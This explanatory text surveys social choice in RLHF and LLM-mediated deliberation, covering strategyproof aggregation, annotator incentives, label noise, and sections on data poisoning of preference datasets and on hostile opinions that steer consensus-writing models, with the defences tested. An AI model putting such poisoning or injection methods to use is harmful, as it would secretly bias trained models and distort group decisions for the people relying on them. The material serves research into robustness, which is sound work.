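The proof turns an election into a training problem by making each alternative a response with its own feature. Annotators value their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. If the method is deterministic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it either always follows the same annotator or has at most two responses it can ever choose. If it follows one annotator, and everyone else ranks that annotator's favourite last and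 their second choice first, the second choice would have provided nearly *k* times as much welfare as the response chosen.

For methods that use chance, the proof relies on Gibbard's theorem about lotteries, under which a strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that let one annotator decide and rules that choose between two fixed responses. Suppose ten annotators have ten different favourites but share a second choice, which each values at 0.99. The shared choice has a total value of 9.9, while each favourite has a total of about 1. Letting a randomly drawn annotator decide never selects the shared choice, and drawing two responses at random rarely includes it if there are many responses.

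This part of the proof seems incomplete. Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be the best policy for every set of utilities that fits a person's ranking, but the construction gives each ranking only one set. A method that also uses the strength of people's preferences might be strategyproof without being one of Gibbard's mixtures. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that describing all strategyproof rules for expected-utility maximisers is a long-standing open problem. The 1/*k* bound is therefore more secure for methods that don't use chance.

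If rewards are never negative, letting one of the *k* annotators decide, chosen uniformly at random, gives an expected total reward of at least 1/*k* of the best possible total. This is because each annotator has a 1/*k* chance of deciding, and when they do, they get at least as much from their own favourite as from the option with the best total.

### Medians of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting which problems the method has to handle. Their method has four steps:

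1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, meaning a region that very probably contains the weights the annotator labelled by. More labels make it smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of possible medians.
4. Work out each policy's lowest score under any of these medians, where a policy is a way of responding to prompts. Choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

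In the example, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for both formality and bullet points, whatever the tenth annotator does, so the model gives X.

The guarantees assume that a developer can set each feature's average anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, regardless of the other features. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if it is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, so exaggerating a weight achieves nothing. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof.

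Estimation errors leave a small incentive to misreport. With *d* features and *n* labels per annotator, the gain is at most proportional to

*κ* √(*d*/*n*),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *κ* is large if the annotator's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the developer could choose. The comparisons have to cover every policy, because a misreport could lead to any of them. Collecting four times as many labels from each person halves the possible gain.

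If annotators are honest, the loss in average welfare is at most proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *κ*\* *k* √(*d*/*n*),

where *κ*\* depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The factor *k* makes large groups expensive. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the last part of the bound constant, so the total number of labels rises eightfold.

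The √(*d*/*k*) part is too optimistic. It relies on a claim that the median weight approaches the average as the number of annotators grows, which is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1 and the median is −1, however many annotators there are. The method would make the model as humourless as possible, although more humour would raise average welfare.

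The box assumption is also implausible for a language model, since adding detail usually makes a response longer. In the construction behind the 1/*k* bound, the feature averages are the probabilities of the different responses, which must add up to 1, so they can't fill a box.

Without the box, the median method is no longer strategyproof. Suppose the nine participants from earlier rate A, B and C, and each alternative has its own feature. With accurate estimates, the method picks the alternative with the highest median rating. This is C, with a median of 9, compared with 1 for B and 0 for A. If three of A's supporters raise their ratings of B from 1 to 10, B's median becomes 10 and B wins. Once two of them have done this, the third can change the winner alone.

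Wojtowicz and colleagues work out which feature averages a model can achieve when it repeatedly chooses between two responses. Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity. If some pairs of responses differ only in accuracy, some only in brevity, and some in both, the achievable averages form a hexagon. They would form a box only if every pair differed in a single feature, which is unlikely for a real set of prompts.

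### Letting random annotators decide

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their voting rules to each question the model will face instead of to each feature, so they don't need a box. The developer estimates which response each person prefers and combines these preferences so that extra support for a response never lowers its chance of selection. People can't gain by exaggerating, because the strength of their preferences doesn't affect the result. This assumes that the developer has already learned everyone's preferences accurately, which is the part of the problem the median method tries to handle.

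One such rule draws a person at random for each question and gives the response that person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace this lottery. If it chooses between responses with suitable probabilities, it can give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would, or as close to it as the developer likes.

How much value this rule loses depends on what we compare it with. Suppose one person values the answer "yes" at 10, and nine people value "no" at 1 each. "Yes" is worth 10 in total and "no" is worth 9, so picking a random person's answer gives 9.1 on average. This is 91% of the best total, far above the 10% guarantee. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains over a coin toss, which gives 9.5 on average. On that scale, the best answer gains 0.5 and a random person's answer loses 0.4. They prove that the worst-case ratio measured this way has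 no limit.

They also applied the rule to preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare, and it lost less in datasets where larger majorities agreed. These results were calculated from fitted preferences with 5 to 20 features, so they don't show how a large language model would behave after training or whether people would label honestly.

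Ordinary RLHF may already resemble this rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the questions in training match those in use, a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect as copying a random annotator's choice on each question. Annotators who always choose the response they prefer can't gain by misreporting, but those who choose partly at random can gain by being more consistent. For example, someone who provides a tenth of the labels and would normally pick X 60% of the time could pick it every time, which has the same average effect as making the model choose X 4 percentage points more often. It seems harsh to call this dishonest, because the annotator does prefer X.

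The result applies to a model that chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If a developer instead trains the model to strongly favour the response with the highest reward, it chooses the Borda winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators can then have a reason to misreport.

### Paying for truthful labels

A developer could also use payments to encourage annotators to label honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews proposals of this kind, such as the Clarke tax. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Under a Clarke tax, an annotator would lose part of their fee whenever their labels changed the result, and a company that wanted the model to recommend its products could easily afford the charge.

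Other schemes pay people based on how their answers compare with everyone else's, which is useful when there is no correct answer to check. The simplest pays two annotators when they agree. But if 70% of annotators prefer X, someone who prefers Y has a 70% chance of agreeing with a random colleague by naming X and only a 30% chance by naming Y. Bayesian truth serum tries to fix this by paying more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Even so, an annotator who cares enough about the trained model may accept a smaller bonus to influence it.

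Many developers probably worry more about carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise, without assuming that annotators have bad intentions. One remedy is to include golden questions, which have known answers, and pay a bonus to people who get them all right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested two kinds, each on 45 annotators. One group got real comparisons that were extremely easy for a reward model, and the other got questions that told them which answer to give. The real comparisons were better at identifying people who labelled the other questions well, although the evidence from such small groups is limited.

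Golden questions give people a reason to pay attention, but they don't stop strategic annotators. Someone who wants to promote a political view can answer every easy question correctly and misreport only on political ones.

### Random errors and targeted changes

How much damage wrong labels do depends heavily on which labels they are. Suppose each label flips independently with probability *η*. If a share *P* of annotators prefer *y* to *z*, the share in the data becomes

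(1 − 2*η*)*P* + *η*.

If every label has the same probability *η* of being flipped, the share of labels favouring one response over another moves towards one half. The order of these shares stays the same if *η* is below one half, so with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, the ranking by Borda score doesn't change. The errors make differences harder to detect, though. If 10% of labels flip, the gaps between shares shrink by a fifth and the developer needs about 56% more labels to compensate. The ranking can change if errors are more common for some pairs, for example because annotators skim long responses.

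Targeted changes don't spread across the dataset as random errors do. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 500 involve a certain company, and annotators choose the more flattering response in half of these. Flipping 1% of all labels at random would affect about five of the 500. But if someone adds 1,000 comparisons about the company that all favour the flattering response, the share favouring flattery rises from 50% to 83%, even though the added comparisons make up only about 1% of the data.

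Changing training data to control a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024) tested it on two public preference datasets, one built from Reddit votes (SHP) and one from comparisons of helpful responses (HH-RLHF). They added comparisons that favoured responses that were positive, or negative, about a chosen company or group. They measured how often a reward model scored such a response above the one people had originally chosen.

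| Dataset | Comparisons added | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Preference for the promoted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 4.6% | 71.8% before, 71.8% after | 22% before, 88% after |
| SHP | 1% | 72.6% before, 72.7% after | 65% before, 90% after |

A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs would have noticed nothing wrong. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained language models on the responses that the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this training doubled how often the model produced the promoted kind of response, and further rounds generally increased the rate. They also describe earlier work in which flipping selected labels made a trained model's replies longer.

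These experiments show that a 1% to 5% share of targeted data can be enough to move a trained model. They used FLAN-T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, so the results don't give a threshold for current systems. The experiments also assume that the developer uses a public dataset without replacing or rechecking its labels.

### Is direct preference optimisation safer?

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly to make the preferred response in each pair more likely. An attacker then has to influence one stage of training instead of two, but it isn't obvious whether this makes the attack easier.

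In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) examine how many comparisons an attacker has to add under RLHF and under DPO. They find that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF the farther the attacker wants to move the model from its original behaviour. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training process, and it covers only simple models in which rewards are weighted sums of features and a response's log-probability depends linearly on its features.

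The advantage for DPO depends on an extra penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. If *λ* is the strength of this penalty, *D* the distance the attacker wants to move the parameters, and *N* the number of existing comparisons, the attacker must add at least about

3.6 *λD*² − *N*

comparisons, ignoring the attacker's margin of error. Without the penalty, this bound is negative and gives no protection. Even with *λ* = 1 and *D* = 10, it is 360 − *N*, which is useless for a dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons. The theory therefore gives developers little reason to choose DPO for its security.

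For RLHF, Nika and colleagues prove only that an attack can succeed by adding comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so fewer might also work. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, interpret the earlier paper as showing that an attacker needs that many.

Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker who can flip existing labels but can't add new comparisons. In the same simple version of DPO, each flip changes the training signal by a limited amount, so any particular change in behaviour requires a minimum number of flips. They also derive certificates that no set of *K* flips can produce that change. A developer could use these to rule out specific attacks, but would have to decide in advance which behaviours to check. The certificates don't yet cover the large neural networks that developers train.

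### Robust training and filtering

If a developer knows that labels flip at random with probability *η*, they can include these errors in the model. Instead of assuming that *y* beats *z* with probability *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), they use

(1 − 2*η*) *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) + *η*.

The correction limits the influence of very surprising labels. Suppose the assumed error rate *η* is 5% and the current scores give *y* a 99% chance of winning, but the label says that *z* won. The label's pull on the difference between the two scores is 0.99 under ordinary training and 0.15 with the correction. For an evenly matched pair, the pull falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. With enough data, the corrected model recovers the scores that honest labels would give, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is right and errors are random. If the developer sets *η* too high, the model treats honest disagreement as error.

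The correction gives little protection against targeted changes. If most comparisons about a company favour flattery, the model learns to predict that preference, so the altered labels no longer conflict with its predictions.

Some methods allow for an adversary who corrupts part of the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe work by Mandal and others in which the adversary can change both the responses and the labels in a fixed share of comparisons, and work by two other groups in which the adversary can only flip labels. No such method can guarantee good results on every prompt. An adversary who controls 1% of a dataset could control every label for 1% of the prompts, and no training method could recover people's preferences on those prompts from the labels alone. A model could therefore do well on average and still behave as the adversary wants on one subject.

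Developers can filter out poisoned comparisons only if they can recognise them. Baumgärtner and colleagues found detection ineffective because the responses they had added closely resembled ordinary ones. Using separate data for the reward model and for the language model's initial training worked better, reducing the effect of the poisoning.

Developers can also filter or weight labels according to who gave them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes doing this for unvetted users by having them compare responses from two models known to differ in quality. A user who often prefers the weaker model's responses is probably careless. But some users may simply like its style, and the developer would lose their views by filtering them out.

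Removing unreliable annotators can change the result even when nobody is attacking it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that these annotators' answers leaned in a particular direction. If the errors had been purely random, removing the annotators would mostly have made existing majorities clearer. The lean could be either a bias worth removing or a real difference of opinion among people who find the questions hard.

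Whether a filter is appropriate depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this role affects how developers should design the training process. If annotators are supposed to apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, it makes sense to remove people who often disagree with the designers. But the same filter removes the people whose answers would be most informative when the developer wants to learn what the public prefers.

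## What changes when a language model aggregates written opinions?

Most ballots let people choose only among alternatives that somebody else has listed. In a written opinion, people can also give reasons, set conditions, suggest a compromise or reject the question. But nobody can add up paragraphs like votes, so some organisers have a language model combine them. The model is then the aggregation rule, and nobody can write down exactly how it gets from the opinions to the result.

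### Drafting a statement the group can accept

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, tries to write a statement that a small group with different views will endorse. Its developers tested it in April and May 2023 on a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the process:

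1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions in a simulated election.
4. The group receives the winning statement, and each participant writes a critique of it.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner.
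6. The participants rank the revised statements themselves, and a voting rule picks the final one.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system fills in the ballots for the simulated election by inferring how much each person likes each draft, instead of asking them. A wrong prediction has the same effect as a misrecorded ballot, but these errors may not cancel out, because the model could make the same mistake about everyone who expresses a view in a similar way.

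About 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This suggests that people liked the statements, but not that the same opinions would produce the same statement again.

### Five statements for 100 people

A single statement can leave a minority unrepresented. Generative social choice instead produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) tried this with 100 people and five statements, so each statement had to represent 20 people.

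The method asks a language model two kinds of question. A discriminative query asks how strongly a particular person would support a particular statement. A generative query asks for a new statement that a given number of people would support as strongly as possible. With 100 people, the method works like this:

1. Ask for the statement that gets the highest possible score from its 20th most enthusiastic supporter.
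2. Assign the 20 people who like this statement most to it, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If the model answers every query correctly, the list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 people would all rate a statement that isn't on the list at least 8 out of 10, then at least one of them is assigned a statement that they also rate at least 8. This holds for any statement that someone could write, including those the model didn't consider.

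This is because all 20 people were still available just before the first of them was assigned a statement, and all 20 would have rated the missing statement at least 8. The model picked the statement with the best 20th-highest score, so that score was also at least 8, and everyone assigned to the statement rates it 8 or more.

### When the model's answers are only roughly right

The same argument shows what happens if the answers contain errors. Suppose each predicted score is within *β* of the person's true score, and the statement the model writes falls short of the best possible 20th-highest predicted score by at most *γ*. If 20 people would all rate a missing statement at least *θ*, at least one of them still gets a statement that they rate at least

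*θ* − 2*β* − *γ*.

The prediction error counts twice because the model can underestimate support for the missing statement and overestimate support for the one it chose. With *θ* = 8 and errors of up to 1 point each, the guarantee falls from 8 to 5.

Small errors therefore weaken the guarantee gradually, but *β* has to bound the error for every person. If the model predicts a score of 3 for a statement that 20 people with an unusual view would rate 9, *β* is at least 6 and the guarantee is worthless. A model that is accurate on average could still fail the people whose scores it predicts least accurately, and they may be the ones who most need the guarantee.

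A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), treats the model as an approximate solver. Its method uses GPT-4o to generate many candidate statements and keeps the one predicted to have the most supporters. Generating many candidates should reduce *γ*, since a wider search is more likely to find a good statement, but it also creates more chances to pick a statement whose support the model has overestimated.

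Evidence on how well models predict people's preferences is mixed. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports that fine-tuned models predicted Brazilians' choices between policies better than a rule that assumed people always side with their preferred candidate, which is a fairly low bar. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) concludes that models are weak at predicting support for new statements, especially on contested topics, where such predictions would be most useful.

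### One hostile opinion

A participant can also write text meant to manipulate the model rather than to express an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions from the 2023 UK experiment, in which groups of about five people answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. The test used 62 yes-or-no policy questions and seven fairly small language models, but not the model from the original experiment.

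For each group, the study replaced one opinion with a hostile text that pushed for or against the policy. It then compared the model's new consensus statement with the one the model had written from the original opinions. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The study kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement matched the human participants' majority view. The misalignment rate is the share of these pairs in which the label changed.

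Texts in favour of the policy turned 58% of disagreeing statements and 79.2% of ambiguous ones into agreement. Texts against it turned 35.3% of agreeing statements and 49.2% of ambiguous ones into disagreement. Texts that gave the model instructions generally worked better than texts that used emotional appeals or false evidence. For nearly all the models, attacks in line with right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those in line with left-wing pro-independence parties.

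Some of these changes may not be failures. Suppose two people agree, two disagree and one is unsure. If a text in favour replaces the unsure opinion, the group has a 3–2 majority in favour, as it would if an ordinary opinion in favour had been added instead. Replacing the opinion with a sincere one on the same side as the text would have shown how much of the change was due to manipulation. Close divisions can't explain every change, though, because a single text shouldn't reverse a 4–1 majority.

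Gudiño-Rosero then added three safeguards to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. The first is a separate reasoning model that looks for hostile texts and deletes them. The second replaces each remaining opinion with a label for its position and a list of its reasons. The third is training the consensus-writing model to reason step by step, counting the positions and identifying the majority before it writes.

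| Safeguards | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, but the misalignment rate fell by only about 10 percentage points. Nearly all the remaining failures must have happened after the hostile text was removed, probably because the untrained model is bad at working out what the majority thinks, even from honest opinions. This would also explain why training it to count helped most. A model given a calculator instead of this training had a misalignment rate of 29.6%.

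The safeguards also changed the direction of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The hostile texts were not designed to get past this detector, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write texts that evade it.

The study tested only the step from opinions to a statement. It left out the critiques and the final ranking, so we can't tell from these rates how often an attack on the full Habermas Machine would succeed.

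### Minority views in summaries

Language models can misrepresent a group even when everyone in it is honest. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. They also asked other people to rate how well summaries reflected their own views, and trained a small model to predict these ratings.

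In another test, 1,000 people gave their opinions on US tariffs and said whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Summaries represented people who thought most Americans disagreed less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. One point on the human raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on this scale, so the gap was up to about 0.6 points. On an open question about how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02, or 0.2 points.

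Zhu and colleagues then used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, or 0.3 points, compared with 0.001 for groups of the same size chosen at random. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models, so an organiser couldn't avoid it by switching between them.

These gaps are modest, and some gap is reasonable. A proportional summary would give a view held by 5% of people about one sentence in twenty, and those people might well feel less represented. The scores are also a model's predictions, which correlated with people's actual ratings at only about 0.5. But the gap appeared in every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

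### Does it matter who comes first?

The evidence that the order of opinions affects summaries is weaker. Zhu and colleagues say in their abstract that order can bias summaries, but when they checked two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, they found no consistent advantage for any position in the list. Reordering the comments could still change a summary without favouring any position on average.

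*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) found an advantage for the first text. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one for abortion rights, one neutral and one against) in all six possible orders. An article's similarity in meaning to the summary was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when it came first. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in these scores. It had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

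The order of texts can matter more when texts by similar people are next to each other. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) had seven models summarise sets of 90 tweets, 30 in each of three American dialects. They measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, then calculated the gap between the best- and worst-represented groups. The table compares this gap for shuffled tweets and for tweets grouped by dialect with the White-aligned group first.

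| Model | Grouped | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The newest model in the table, Claude 3 Opus, was barely affected. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports low position bias in reasoning models, but it tested them on answering questions from several documents rather than summarising opinions.

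Shuffling the opinions is an easy precaution, but in a group of five, one person's opinion still has to come first. An organiser can run the model on several random orders and check whether the resulting statements agree. The dataset from the UK experiment includes about 20 random orders of each group's opinions for a similar reason.

When a language model summarises written opinions, order effects and missing minorities are opposite failures of robustness. Plurality and Borda give the same result whatever order the ballots are counted in, so a summary that changes with the order of the opinions is responding to something unrelated to people's preferences. A summary that leaves out a minority responds too little to preferences. It might have been the same if the minority had written the opposite, much as a constant rule elects A whatever people answer.

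### What a final vote can and can't correct

A final vote lets participants overrule the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a group will love a draft, the group can rank it last. Participants can also vote down a draft that a hostile text has distorted, if a better draft is on the ballot. People can still rank the drafts strategically or vote under fake identities, as in any other election.

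But participants can't vote for a draft that the model never wrote. Suppose the nine participants' alternatives are possible statements, and the model drafts only A and C. C wins by 5 votes to 4, although B would have beaten C by 6 to 3. The ballots wouldn't reveal this, because B isn't on them. If all the drafts share a slant, because they come from the same model and the same opinions, the vote can at best choose the least slanted one.

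A majority vote also does little for a minority whose views are missing from every draft, since the majority may be happy with all the drafts. The minority can object in critiques before the final vote, but how their objections are used depends on the same model. In a consultation with 1,000 people, participants can easily check whether a summary includes their own view, but few will read enough of the other opinions to notice whose views it leaves out.

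Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a stricter test for the chosen statement, based on the proportional veto core. Roughly, a fifth of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than four fifths of all possible statements. Using only a sample of people and statements, their method has a high probability of finding a statement that approximately passes this test. This protects minorities better than a majority vote among a few drafts. But if the statements come from a language model that rarely writes what a minority would like, the test has the same bias.

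Another option is to keep the model from writing anything. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses participants' votes on one another's opinions to select a representative set of the original texts. This prevents a model from distorting anyone's words or leaving out a group through careless summarising, but it also excludes any compromise that no participant proposed.
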